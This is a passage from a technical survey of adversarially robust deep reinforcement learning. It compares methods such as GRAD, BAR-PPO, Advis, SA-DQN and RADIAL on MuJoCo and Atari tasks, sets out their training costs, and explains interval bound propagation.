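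Under coupled attacks on the observations, GRAD's average reward was 45% higher than that of the strongest alternative. In a further test that limited the mean of the last ten perturbations, GRAD outscored PA-ATLA on Hopper (2,869 to 2,334), Walker2d (3,134 to 2,137), HalfCheetah (4,439 to 3,669) and Ant (3,617 to 2,689). WocaR came closer than PA-ATLA on three of the four tasks, trailing GRAD by 5% on HalfCheetah.

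These comparisons favour GRAD in two ways. It trained on coupled perturbations, whereas the standard PA-ATLA agent didn't. It also trained for 10 million steps on the easier tasks and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, while the ATLA baselines trained for 2 million or 10 million. The main comparison includes a PA-ATLA agent trained on coupled perturbations, which removes the first advantage but not the second.

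In a side result from the GRAD experiments, loosening the coupling limit made the attack on a WocaR agent less effective. An optimal adversary can't get weaker this way, because the looser limit allows every perturbation that the tighter one does. The learned adversary must have missed stronger attacks that were available to it, and the tighter limit had helped by narrowing the search. A tester can therefore add a coupled adversary to the usual set, even if nobody expects real perturbations to be coupled.

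### Choosing a policy at run time

A policy trained for the worst case gives up reward when attacks are weak or absent. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, train several policies and let the agent choose among them after deployment. On HalfCheetah, one policy might earn 7,117 without an attack and −660 under the SA-RL attack, while another might earn 6,157 without an attack and 5,058 under SA-RL. An agent that can find out whether it is under attack can use the policy that earns more in that situation.

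The PROTECTED method starts by giving every policy equal weight. It draws one policy at random before each episode, uses it for the whole episode, and then recalculates the weights so that policies with more accumulated reward become more likely to be drawn. Before adding an episode's reward to a policy's total, it divides the reward by the probability of having drawn that policy, to compensate for some policies being drawn less often.

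The set must be small, or the agent will spend too long trying poor choices. Training therefore looks for *non-dominated* policies. A policy is dominated if some mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker, and leaving it out loses nothing. For a set of N policies and episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the agent's expected shortfall per episode after T episodes is at most

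2H √(N log N / T) + gap.

The shortfall is measured against the best single policy in hindsight. The gap is the most that a policy outside the set could gain over the best one inside it, against any attacker. With five policies and no gap, the bound guarantees a shortfall below 10% of the maximum reward only after about 3,200 episodes. Adaptation may be much faster in practice. Liu and colleagues report higher rewards on MuJoCo tasks both with and without attacks.

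They also prove that no method can guarantee efficient adaptation over all possible policies, even if the adversary can use only one false observation in each state. Their counterexample relies on confusing two states with very different dynamics, so it may not apply to small budgets in robot control. Some tasks also need a large set of policies before the gap becomes small.

PROTECTED suits an agent that plays many episodes, can measure its own reward and survives its failures. It offers little to a car that crashes in the first episode, because the outcome of that episode depends on the policy the agent happens to draw.

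### Training against a milder adversary

GRAD and PROTECTED add policies to the defence, whereas *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness* questions whether it is good to train against the strongest adversary. Its experiments compare ordinary PPO, PPO trained against the strongest adversary, and BAR-PPO, which is trained against a milder one. The numbers are again natural reward and lowest reward under attack, and those for BAR-PPO are for the median of 17 agents.

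| Task | Ordinary PPO | Strongest adversary | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest adversary reduces the natural reward by 32% to 72%, far more than plain ATLA did in 2021. On Ant, it also protects much better than plain ATLA did, so its adversary was probably stronger than ATLA's, although the two set-ups differ in other ways.

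The proposed explanation is that a strong adversary makes better policies harder to reach. PPO improves a policy in small steps, and the path from a cautious policy to a better one may pass through policies that are easy to attack. Those intermediate policies earn very little against a strong adversary, so PPO returns to the cautious policy and stays there. In one very small task, training got stuck at a poor solution from about a third of the starting policies.

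BAR-PPO's adversary tries to change the agent's action probabilities as much as possible, as MAD does, rather than to do the most harm. BAR-PPO also includes some ordinary PPO training. Changing the adversary alone raised natural reward by 75% to 156%. It also raised the lowest reward under attack by 4% on Hopper and by 61% to 209% in the other environments. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* weakens its attacks by a different rule and also finds that the agent keeps more of its natural reward.

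This complicates the case for learned adversaries, because BAR-PPO trains on a gradient attack and still holds up against SA-RL and PA-AD. Critic attacks may have worked poorly in training more because of the critic than because they use gradients. However, the study doesn't include ATLA or PA-ATLA. The lowest rewards that Sun and colleagues report for PA-ATLA are higher than BAR-PPO's on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, and lower on Walker2d. Each team trained its own agents and ran its own attack search, so these figures don't show which method is stronger.

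## Counting the cost of training

A developer who trains against a learned adversary pays for a second network, extra simulator steps and a search for settings that make the adversary dangerous. Gradient attacks avoid most of that but give the agent's own network more work. A simple model puts these expenses on one bill:

total cost = K · ( c₁ · gradient evaluations + c₂ · simulator steps ) + testing.

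A gradient evaluation is one forward and one backward pass through a network for a single observation. The constants c₁ and c₂ are the hours or money needed for one gradient evaluation and one simulator step, respectively. K is the number of training runs, including those the developer discards while tuning. The formula excludes lost natural reward because that loss occurs after training, in every episode the finished agent plays.

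### A worked count for PPO on Hopper

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO on Hopper for 976 rounds of 2,048 steps, or about 2 million steps. PPO goes through each round's data 10 times, so the policy network needs about 20 million gradient evaluations. Attacks add to that as follows:

| Training | Extra evaluations | Total | Relative to ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0 | 20 million | 1 |
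| One-step attack on each collected observation | 2 million | 22 million | 1.1 |
| Ten-step attack on half of them | 10 million | 30 million | 1.5 |
| Ten-step attack on each collected observation | 20 million | 40 million | 2 |
| One-step attack at every update | 20 million | 40 million | 2 |
| Ten-step attack at every update | 200 million | 220 million | 11 |

An attack run during play perturbs each observation once, and PPO reuses the perturbed observation in all 10 passes. An attack run at every update recomputes the perturbations in each pass, so they are always computed against the current weights, but this takes ten times as many evaluations.

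The count leaves out the value network, which PPO also trains with 10 passes over the data. Including it doubles the ordinary total to 40 million and lowers the last ratio from 11 to 6. The count also ignores that an attack's backward pass takes slightly less computation than a training pass, because it needs no gradients for the weights. The simulator's running time is not included either.

Because of batching, an attack that needs fewer gradient evaluations can take longer to run. PPO updates the network on 64 observations at once, so a ten-step attack at every update adds about 3 million calls to the network. During play, the attack has to finish before the agent can act, so with a single simulator each call handles one observation and the attack adds 20 million calls. The Hopper network has only about 5,000 weights, so a call with 64 observations takes little longer than a call with one.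 The attack during play may therefore take longer than the attack during updates, even though it needs a tenth of the gradient evaluations.

Timings on HalfCheetah support this. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports how long several robust versions of PPO spend on each part of training. PA-ATLA, which unlike ATLA computes a one-step gradient attack each time the agent acts, spent 3.7 times as long as ATLA collecting and processing data. The extra time alone was longer than a complete run of ordinary PPO, although the count makes a one-step attack during play look minor.

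### Why a learned adversary needs more simulator steps

Gradient attacks use observations that the agent already collects, so they add no simulator steps. A learned adversary needs its own experience. If it and the agent take equal turns training, the number of simulator steps doubles, from 2 million to 4 million in the Hopper example. If the adversary gets m turns for each of the agent's, the total is (1 + m) times the original.

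How much extra environment steps add to training time depends on how long each step takes. In Andam and colleagues' timings, ordinary PPO spent only about a fifth of its time collecting and processing data, so a method that doubled the optimisation work alone would take about 79% longer. If the simulator were ten times slower, the same method would take only 27% longer, while a learned adversary that doubled both data collection and optimisation would still take 100% longer. On a physical robot, where each step takes real time and wears out the hardware, the adversary's extra steps could easily be the largest added burden.

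If the agent and the adversary take equal turns training, the adversary may also get too little training. Liang and colleagues point out that the adversary's learning problem can be harder than the agent's and need more experience, especially when the observations are images. They add that neither ATLA nor PA-ATLA has a DQN version, because alternating training with DQN can take so much computation.

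Liang and colleagues tested what happens without the extra training steps. They cut training for the two methods from 5 million steps to 2 million on three tasks, and from 10 million to 7.5 million on Ant. The table gives the natural reward and the lowest reward under five attacks.

| Task | ATLA, full | ATLA, shortened | PA-ATLA, full | PA-ATLA, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,265 / 1,135 | 3,449 / 1,529 | 3,429 / 1,458 |
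| Walker2d | 3,842 / 1,224 | 2,664 / 1,544 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 3,047 / 1,987 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,157 / 2,576 | 4,817 / 1,856 | 6,289 / 3,840 | 5,023 / 3,085 |
| Ant | 5,359 / 220 | 4,249 / −349 | 5,469 / 2,986 | 4,533 / 1,765 |

On Hopper, 60% of the training steps made almost no difference. On Ant, cutting the steps by a quarter reduced PA-ATLA's lowest reward by 41%. On Walker2d, the ATLA agent with shortened training did better under attack than the fully trained one, but its natural reward was 31% lower. Each of these figures describes a single agent.

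### Measured training times

Zhang and colleagues compare SA-DQN, which penalises the network when a perturbation could change its action, with an ordinary DQN on Atari. On one GPU, the ordinary DQN took about 15 hours to train for 6 million frames. SA-DQN took about 40 hours (2.7 times as long) when it used gradient steps to search for the perturbation, and about 50 hours (3.3 times as long) when it used verified bounds. SA-DQN trains without the penalty for the first quarter of the run. If that quarter runs at ordinary speed, the rest takes about 3.2 times as long as ordinary training with gradient steps and 4.1 times as long with verified bounds.

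Oikarinen and colleagues measured training times on their own, newer hardware of 35 hours for SA-DQN and 17 hours for their method, RADIAL-DQN. RADIAL takes an agent that has already learned the game and trains it further with a loss built from verified bounds. The 17 hours cover both the 6 million steps of ordinary training and the 4.5 million steps of robust training that follow. They describe RADIAL-DQN as roughly six times faster to train than SA-DQN, which can only refer to the robust phase, and that phase would then take about 6 of the 17 hours. The sixfold figure is therefore relevant only to developers who already have a trained agent, since anyone else needs the full 17 hours.

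Liang and colleagues report training times of 35 hours for SA-DQN, 17 for RADIAL-DQN and 18 for their own method, WocaR-DQN, which uses bounds to estimate the agent's worst-case value. WocaR-DQN also begins with ordinary training, giving its worst-case term zero weight for the first 2 million steps. The SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN times match those reported by Oikarinen and colleagues, but Liang and colleagues state that every method trained for 6 million frames, while Oikarinen and colleagues' 17 hours cover 10.5 million steps. Because the times match despite this difference, the two sets of figures may not be independent measurements.

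The next table combines two sets of timings for robot control. The hours and simulator steps come from Liang and colleagues, who ran everything on the same type of GPU. The last column shows time relative to ordinary PPO and comes from Andam and colleagues, who trained each method for 2 million steps.

| Method | Hopper: hours / million steps | Ant: hours / million steps | HalfCheetah: relative time |
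|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3.0 / 2.0 | 8.9 / 10.0 | 1.9 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3.2 / 4.0 | 10.2 / 10.0 | 2.0 |
| WocaR-PPO | 2.3 / 2.0 | 8.7 / 7.5 | 2.1 |
| ATLA | 5.6 / 5.0 | 12.8 / 10.0 | 2.1 |
| PA-ATLA | 5.2 / 5.0 | 12.3 / 10.0 | 3.9 |

WocaR-PPO needs less than half the time and steps of the two ATLA methods on Hopper, and Liang and colleagues report very similar savings on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. On Ant it saves about 30% of the time, though their text gives 4 hours for Ant and their table gives 8.7. WocaR-PPO saves time almost entirely by stopping after fewer steps. On Hopper, it takes 1.15 hours per million steps and ATLA takes 1.12. Andam and colleagues also found that the two methods take nearly the same time for the same number of steps.

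The comparison with SA-PPO is less consistent. Liang and colleagues found WocaR-PPO 23% faster on Hopper, although it does everything SA-PPO does and trains an additional network. Andam and colleagues, who wrote their own versions of all the methods, found WocaR-PPO 14% slower. Differences in code can evidently outweigh differences between methods. The ratios in the last column may also be somewhat high, because ordinary PPO collected its data as quickly as a method that ran five simulators in parallel, while the robust methods in the table ran two.

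Oikarinen and colleagues report two more comparisons of training time for RADIAL. On ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, an ordinary PPO agent took about 4 hours to train and a robust one about 8. With A3C on Atari, 20 million steps of ordinary training took about 4 hours, as did 10 million steps of robust training, so each robust step again took about twice as long.

All of these ratios are far below 11, partly because most of the methods use bounds instead of the ten-step attack, and partly because the networks account for only some of the running time. None of them is for the simplest form of adversarial training, in which PGD perturbs the observations of an otherwise ordinary agent. The gradient version of SA-DQN is the closest to it.

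### Tuning and testing

The factor K often affects total compute more than the choice of method does. Zhang and colleagues chose SA-DQN's penalty weight from three values. Trying all three on four games, at 40 GPU-hours per run, would take 480 GPU-hours, compared with 60 for four ordinary agents. For SA-PPO they chose from six values. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the tuning needed for RADIAL-DQN by tuning it on Pong and reusing nearly all of the settings in the other games. Even so, they estimate that all their ProcGen work took 200 to 300 GPU-hours, while training one ordinary and one robust agent for each of the three games would take about 36.

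Repeated runs multiply the training time further. For each method, Liang and colleagues report an agent with medium performance out of 30. Training 30 WocaR-PPO agents on Hopper at 2.3 hours each takes 69 hours.

Testing can take more computation than training. Andam and colleagues attacked each agent with 2,328 learned attackers: 1,296 for PA-AD, 600 for SA-RL and 432 for Robust Sarsa. Testing six methods took about 8,292 CPU-hours per task, or nearly 1,400 per method, not counting the tests they used to choose settings. A RADIAL-PPO agent takes about 1.5 hours to train on an eight-core desktop processor. That is at most about 12 core-hours, less than 1% of the testing time per method.

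A tester can't avoid the full search by reusing the best attackers from an earlier project. Andam and colleagues ran the same 432 PA-AD settings against six defences and found little overlap between the strongest 5% for each defence. Searching a random sample of settings takes less work but finds somewhat weaker attacks. In their trial with Robust Sarsa, they tried samples of 7 to 56 settings. Larger samples came closer to the full search of 432, but none found a stronger attack than it did. A developer could use small samples to reject weak agents early and save the full search for the agent that might be deployed.

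### Lost natural reward as a cost

Whether giving up natural reward for robustness is a good bargain depends on how often attacks happen. If an attack occurs in a share p of episodes, a robust agent earns more on average than an ordinary one when

p > natural reward lost / ( natural reward lost + attack reward gained ).

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* reports natural rewards and lowest attack rewards for several methods on the same four tasks, which is enough to calculate how often attacks must occur for adversarial training to be worthwhile. On Hopper, training against the strongest adversary reduced natural reward by 980 points and raised the lowest reward under attack by 922, so it improves average reward only if attacks occur in more than 52% of episodes.

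| Task | Strongest adversary | WocaR-PPO | SA-PPO | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 52% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Walker2d | 73% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| HalfCheetah | 74% | 12% | 14% | 6% |
| Ant | 44% | 21% | under 1% | 6% |

A threshold of 0% means that the robust agent earned more reward in both conditions. Training against the strongest adversary is not worthwhile for most purposes, because few agents are attacked in half of their episodes. BAR-PPO, which trains against a milder adversary, is worthwhile even when attacks are rare.

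The thresholds assume that reward measures everything the owner cares about. If a fall destroys the robot, the damage may far exceed the lost reward, and a much lower share of attacks would justify the same training. The share isn't fixed either, since an attacker has more reason to attack an agent that collapses easily.

The percentage of reward an agent loses under attack is a misleading substitute for these figures. On Ant, the agent trained against the strongest adversary loses only 3% and the BAR-PPO agent loses 44%, but the BAR-PPO agent still earns more reward in its worst case.

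Some tasks, such as the three-state ring, force a trade-off between robustness and natural reward, but in others robust training has raised natural reward. On Humanoid without an attack, Zhang and colleagues' ordinary PPO agent scored 5,271 and the gradient version of SA-PPO scored 6,624. They trained each method at least 15 times and found the same advantage across the runs, so a lucky seed doesn't explain the difference.

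Within one method, though, developers usually have to choose between natural reward and reward under attack. Liang and colleagues trained WocaR-PPO with 40 different weights on the worst-case term. As the weight rose, reward under attack rose and natural reward fell. Finding the preferred balance requires repeated training runs, and 40 runs on Hopper would take 92 hours.

### Adversarial importance sampling

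Andam and colleagues propose Advis, a method that reuses the unattacked experience PPO has just collected to estimate the reward the agent would have received under attack. This is meant to reduce training computation, since Advis needs neither an adversary with its own simulator steps nor an additional network.

The method first computes verified bounds on the action that the policy would choose for any observation within the budget. It then looks at each action the agent actually took. If the action turned out better than expected, Advis finds the lowest probability that the bounds allow for it. If the action turned out worse, it finds the highest. The result is a pessimistic probability, π_worst, for every recorded action. Importance sampling, a standard statistical technique for judging one policy from another's data, then multiplies the return of each recorded sequence by

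w = Π π_worst(aₖ | sₖ) / π_old(aₖ | sₖ),

where π_old is the policy that collected the data and the product runs over the steps. Sequences of good actions count for less and sequences of bad actions for more. The weighted average estimates the return under attack, and training can raise that estimate directly or penalise its distance from the ordinary return.

The product is also the method's main difficulty. If an attack could reduce the probability of each good action by a fifth, a sequence of three such actions would have a weight of 0.51, but a sequence of 100 would have a weight of about 2 in 10 billion. Long sequences then contribute almost nothing, or a few with very large weights determine the estimate. Advis limits this problem by using short windows, raising the budget gradually, and rescaling or capping the weights.

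Advis's design creates two further weaknesses. It sets the pessimistic probability separately for each recorded action, so the probabilities for all possible actions may not add up to 1, and the usual proofs that importance sampling gives a correct average don't apply directly. It also uses unattacked play to assess whether an action was good, which makes it short-sighted in the same way as Robust Sarsa.

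With batches of about the usual size, Advis took 1.4 times as long to train as ordinary PPO, less than any other robust method in the comparison. Computing the bounds took about a fifth of that time. A version with five parallel simulators and larger batches took 0.74 times as long as ordinary PPO, but larger batches could probably speed up ordinary PPO as well. Tuning may use up some of the time saved, since none of the three training losses that the researchers tried was best on every task.

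The rewards show where the rest of the bill went. Each cell gives the natural reward and the lowest reward under the learned attackers.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |
| SA-PPO | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| WocaR-PPO | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
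| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |

Advis has the highest reward under attack on all three tasks, although its lead over RADIAL-PPO on HalfCheetah is small. But it earns about a quarter less natural reward than SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d. By the same calculation as before, Advis is a better choice than SA-PPO only if attacks occur in more than 28% of episodes on HalfCheetah, 46% on Walker2d and 68% on Hopper. On Walker2d, SA-PPO does better under attack when reward is averaged over more than the strongest 2% of attackers.

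The other methods did much worse in Andam and colleagues' tests than in the papers that introduced them. WocaR-PPO's lowest reward on HalfCheetah was −89, compared with 4,269 in Liang and colleagues' tests. Andam and colleagues used far more attackers, a small network without memory, and only 2 million steps. They also left out the smoothness penalty that ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR usually include. This isolates what each idea contributes, but a developer would normally use the full versions, and nobody outside the team has yet compared those with Advis.

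### Shortcuts from image classification

Some methods for reducing the computation needed to train robust classifiers, where researchers have faced the problem for longer, also work in reinforcement learning. The clearest case is the use of bounds that are faster to compute. Zhang and colleagues avoided interval bound propagation in SA-DQN because its loose bounds can make training unstable, and used a tighter, slower method from work on classifiers. Oikarinen and colleagues designed RADIAL to tolerate the loose bounds. Its PPO version takes about two thirds as long as SA-PPO on robot tasks, and its DQN version does about as well with loose bounds as with tight ones on BankHeist and Pong. When Oikarinen and colleagues gave SA-DQN the loose bounds, it still won at Pong but scored 0 on BankHeist, so saving time this way depends on a loss function that suits loose bounds.

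RADIAL, SA-DQN and SA-PPO have also adopted the practice of gradually raising the perturbation budget from zero during training. SA-DQN and the DQN version of RADIAL first train without any robust loss, and each step takes the least computation during this phase.

"Free" adversarial training, another shortcut for classifiers, should in theory suit PPO well, but none of the methods timed here uses it. It goes through the same batch several times, keeps each perturbation from one pass to the next, and uses a single backward pass to update both the perturbation and the network. PPO already makes 10 passes over its data, so moving each stored perturbation one step per pass would give it 10 steps. Even with a separate backward pass for the perturbation, this would double the Hopper count instead of multiplying it by 11. However, the perturbations would be weak in the early passes and reach full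 strength just before PPO discards the batch.

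## Training with verified bounds instead of attacks

Bound-based training replaces the attack with verified bounds that cover every observation in B(s), and adds a penalty to the loss whenever those bounds allow a bad action. It needs no adversary and no extra simulator steps. Its main weakness is that loose bounds may penalise an agent for mistakes that no perturbation could cause.

### Interval bound propagation and tighter relaxations

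Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with an interval from x − ε to x + ε for each input number and computes an interval for each number in the next layer. A layer with weights W and offsets b turns inputs with midpoints c and half-widths r into outputs with midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged, then acts on both ends of each interval. Repeating this through the network gives an interval for the Q-value of each action.

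A very small network shows how this works and where it loses precision. It has two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and two hidden units, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The Q-value of action A is the sum of the hidden units, which is 2, and the Q-value of action B is always 1.7, so the agent chooses A. With ε = 0.1, IBP proceeds as follows:

1. x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1.
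2. Each hidden unit lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
3. The Q-value of A lies between 1.6 and 2.4.

IBP can't certify the choice because its lower limit for A is below 1.7. The choice is still safe, because both hidden units stay positive, so x₂ cancels out of their sum and A is exactly 2x₁, which is never less than 1.8. IBP misses this cancellation in the last step because it treats the hidden units as if both could reach 0.8 at once, although one does so only when x₂ = 0.1 and the other only when x₂ = −0.1.

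With ε = 0.05, IBP bounds A between 1.8 and 2.2 and certifies the choice. IBP's lower limit for A is 2 − 4ε, while the true minimum is 2 − 2ε. IBP therefore certifies the choice only for budgets below 0.075, although it is safe for any budget below 0.15.

The loss of precision can grow with every layer. In the Atari network that Oikarinen and colleagues used, each unit in the second layer adds up 512 numbers and each unit in the third adds up 576. IBP bounds each sum as if all the numbers in it could take their worst values at the same time.

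Tighter methods track how the hidden units depend on the inputs. In the small network, both hidden units have positive inputs throughout, so ReLU changes nothing and a program can substitute backwards from the output: (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) = 2x₁. This gives the exact minimum of 1.8. If the input z to a ReLU can be either negative or positive, exact substitution no longer works because the graph has a bend. A *convex relaxation* encloses the bent graph in a simpler region. For z between −1 and 3, for example, the output lies on or below the line 0.75(z + 1), which passes through both ends of the graph. At z = 0 this line allows an output of 0.75 when the true output is 0, so the relaxation is not exact.

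According to Zhang and colleagues, IBP requires about twice as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network. They chose a method that uses IBP for the intermediate layers and backward substitution for the output. In the best case, this method takes three times as long as an ordinary pass, while the tightest relaxations can be orders of magnitude slower.

The limits are formulas in the network's weights, so gradient descent can bring them closer together. If training changed both hidden units of the small network to ReLU(x₁), the Q-value of A would still be 2x₁ near this input, but IBP would find the exact range of 1.8 to 2.2. Bound-based training can therefore make an agent easier to verify without changing its behaviour. It can also narrow the intervals by making the network respond less to everything on the screen, including the ball.

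### Keeping the preferred action in place

*Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) introduced RS-DQN, the forerunner of these methods. RS-DQN splits a DQN agent into two networks. One learns Q-values in the usual way, and the other, the *student*, learns to imitate the actions with the highest Q-values. The student's training uses these actions as the correct labels for screens, so it can use bound-based methods designed for image classifiers. The robustness constraint applies only to the student, so it interferes little with learning the Q-values.

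The student was much weaker than an ordinary agent on the harder games. Without an attack, it scored 239 in BankHeist and 12,107 in RoadRunner, while ordinary DQN agents score about 1,300 and 45,000. A four-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255 reduced its RoadRunner score to 5,753.

Zhang and colleagues removed the student and added a penalty to the agent's own loss. The SA in SA-DQN, SA-PPO and SA-DDPG stands for "state-adversarial", as in SA-MDP. For each state s in a training batch, with a\* as the agent's preferred action, SA-DQN adds

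max { max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a\* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*) ], −c }.

The inner expression is positive if some perturbation makes another action look better than a\*. The penalty stops falling once a\* leads every alternative by at least c under every perturbation.

The inner maximum is the same kind of problem that an attacker solves. PGD can search for the worst ŝ, and in the small network with ε = 0.1 it would find x₁ = 0.9 and a value of 1.7 − 1.8 = −0.1. IBP instead computes an upper limit on the maximum, which here is 1.7 − 1.6 = 0.1. If training reduces this limit, the true maximum is guaranteed to be no higher than the new limit. Reducing the value that PGD finds gives no such guarantee, because PGD may have missed a worse perturbation.

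Even when it uses PGD, this method differs from adversarial training on perturbed observations. The agent plays on clean screens and learns its Q-values from clean experience, and the attack affects only the penalty.

SA-PPO penalises changes in the whole action distribution. Its penalty for one state is

½ · max over ŝ in B(s) of ( μ(ŝ) − μ(s) )ᵀ Σ⁻¹ ( μ(ŝ) − μ(s) ),

which is half the quantity that the MAD attack maximises. For a PPO agent whose variance doesn't depend on the state, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its action distributions at s and ŝ. The distance D in the bound on lost return can't exceed the square root of half that divergence, so a small penalty at every state would also keep D small. Training, however, adds the penalty up over sampled states, while the bound depends on the worst state anywhere.

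DDPG picks a single action in each state, so D jumps to 1 if the action changes at all. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by treating each action as if it had a little Gaussian noise added. D is then roughly proportional to the distance between the actions at s and ŝ, and SA-DDPG penalises the largest such distance within B(s).

The table compares the two ways of solving the inner maximum. Each cell gives the natural reward followed by the reward under attack. For DQN, the attack is ten-step PGD. For PPO and DDPG, it is the strongest of five attacks, which include MAD and Robust Sarsa but no learned adversary.

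| Task | Penalty from an attack | Penalty from bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway, DQN | 33.9 / 23.7 | 30.0 / 30.0 |
| BankHeist, DQN | 1,245 / 1,006 | 1,235 / 1,232 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 34,032 / 20,402 | 44,638 / 44,732 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |
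| Hopper, DDPG | 3,068 / 1,609 | 3,128 / 1,202 |
| Walker2d, DDPG | 3,318 / 1,210 | 4,540 / 1,986 |
| Ant, DDPG | 2,186 / 2,007 | 2,254 / 1,820 |

On three of the four Atari games, training with bounds gave clearly better protection than training with attacks. The agents trained with a PGD penalty lost reward under PGD attacks, even though they had trained on them. With PPO, the attack-based penalty gave higher rewards under attack on all three robot tasks, and the DDPG results are mixed. A likely reason is that a robot's observation contains only a few numbers, so an attack can search it fairly well, and the looseness of the bounds does more harm than the perturbations the attack misses. When an observation has thousands of pixels, the missed perturbations matter more.

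Both versions do much better than an undefended agent. An ordinary DDPG agent scored 142 under attack on Ant and 790 on Walker2d. The penalty also raised the natural reward on both tasks, from 1,487 on Ant and 1,870 on Walker2d. On a pole-balancing task, an ordinary DDPG agent fell from 1,000 to 92 under attack. The agent trained on bounds kept all 1,000 points, and the one trained with an attack-based penalty kept 423.

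### RADIAL's overlap loss

SA-DQN requires the same lead c in every state, however similar the actions are. Oikarinen and colleagues report that this lead is 1. When the correct Q-values differ by less than that, training has to move them too far apart to satisfy the penalty. In the small network, for example, A should be worth 2 and B 1.7. The researchers also found that an SA-DQN agent consistently overestimated its Q-values in an episode of Freeway.

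RADIAL adjusts the required lead to the actions. Its total loss is κ times the ordinary loss plus (1 − κ) times an overlap loss, with κ = 0.8 for DQN. If the agent took action a in state s, the overlap loss is the sum over the other actions y of

Qdiff · max( 0, Q_upper(y) − Q_lower(a) + ½ Qdiff ),

where Qdiff = max( 0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y) ), and Q_upper and Q_lower are the limits that IBP gives.

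For the small network with ε = 0.1, Qdiff is 2 − 1.7 = 0.3. The upper limit for B is 1.7, the lower limit for A is 1.6, and the required margin is 0.15, so the second factor is 1.7 − 1.6 + 0.15 = 0.25 and the loss is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. With ε = 0.05, IBP certifies the choice, but the loss is still 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 because A's lower limit of 1.8 is below the required 1.85. The loss reaches zero when ε is 0.0375 or less.

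Multiplying by Qdiff makes the loss small when two actions are almost equally good. RADIAL therefore puts little weight on preventing harmless swaps, such as "up and fire" for "up" in Pong. Training treats Qdiff as a constant, so the network can't lower the loss by giving good and bad actions similar Q-values.

A margin equal to the whole of Qdiff would be impossible to meet unless the intervals had no width. When Oikarinen and colleagues raised the margin from half to three quarters of Qdiff, the BankHeist agent scored exactly 896 and the RoadRunner agent exactly 4,870, both without an attack and at every attack budget they tried. They think the agents had collapsed to a simple policy. Such a policy is robust because it hardly uses the screen. RoadRunner agents with the usual margin of half scored 44,495. Lowering the margin to a quarter hardly affected the natural reward in BankHeist but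 cut it to 20,385 in RoadRunner.

Loose bounds make this problem worse. In the small network with ε = 0.1, no perturbation can change the action, but the loss is still 0.075, so training alters the weights anyway. It might find weights that are easier to bound, but shrinking the weights is an easy way to reduce the loss because the half-widths in IBP are proportional to the size of the weights. Smaller weights also reduce the differences that the network needs to tell one situation from another.

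Tighter bounds don't always produce a better agent, though. In RoadRunner, RADIAL had a natural score of 44,495 and a score of 23,820 under PGD at 5/255 when trained with IBP, compared with 35,240 and 18,315 when trained with a tighter relaxation. In Freeway, the tighter bounds slightly raised the natural score and lowered the score at 5/255. IBP's simpler formulas may make the training loss easier to minimize with gradient descent, although differences between training runs could also explain the results.

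Oikarinen and colleagues also tried a loss that is a strict upper bound on the ordinary DQN loss under any perturbation. It worked worse, although it sounds more principled. In RoadRunner the agent scored 40,815 without an attack, 4,240 under PGD at 1/255 and 0 at 3/255. In Freeway it scored 21.75 in every condition, which might happen if the agent ignored the screen.

RADIAL-PPO does use a strict upper limit of this kind, because with continuous actions the network has no separate output for each action, so there are no intervals to compare. It relies on the same pessimistic action probabilities as Advis.

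The next table gives Oikarinen and colleagues' Atari results under ten-step PGD. They trained every robust agent with a budget of 1/255, so the last two columns show results for perturbations larger than that budget.

| Game | Method | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −20 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
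| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
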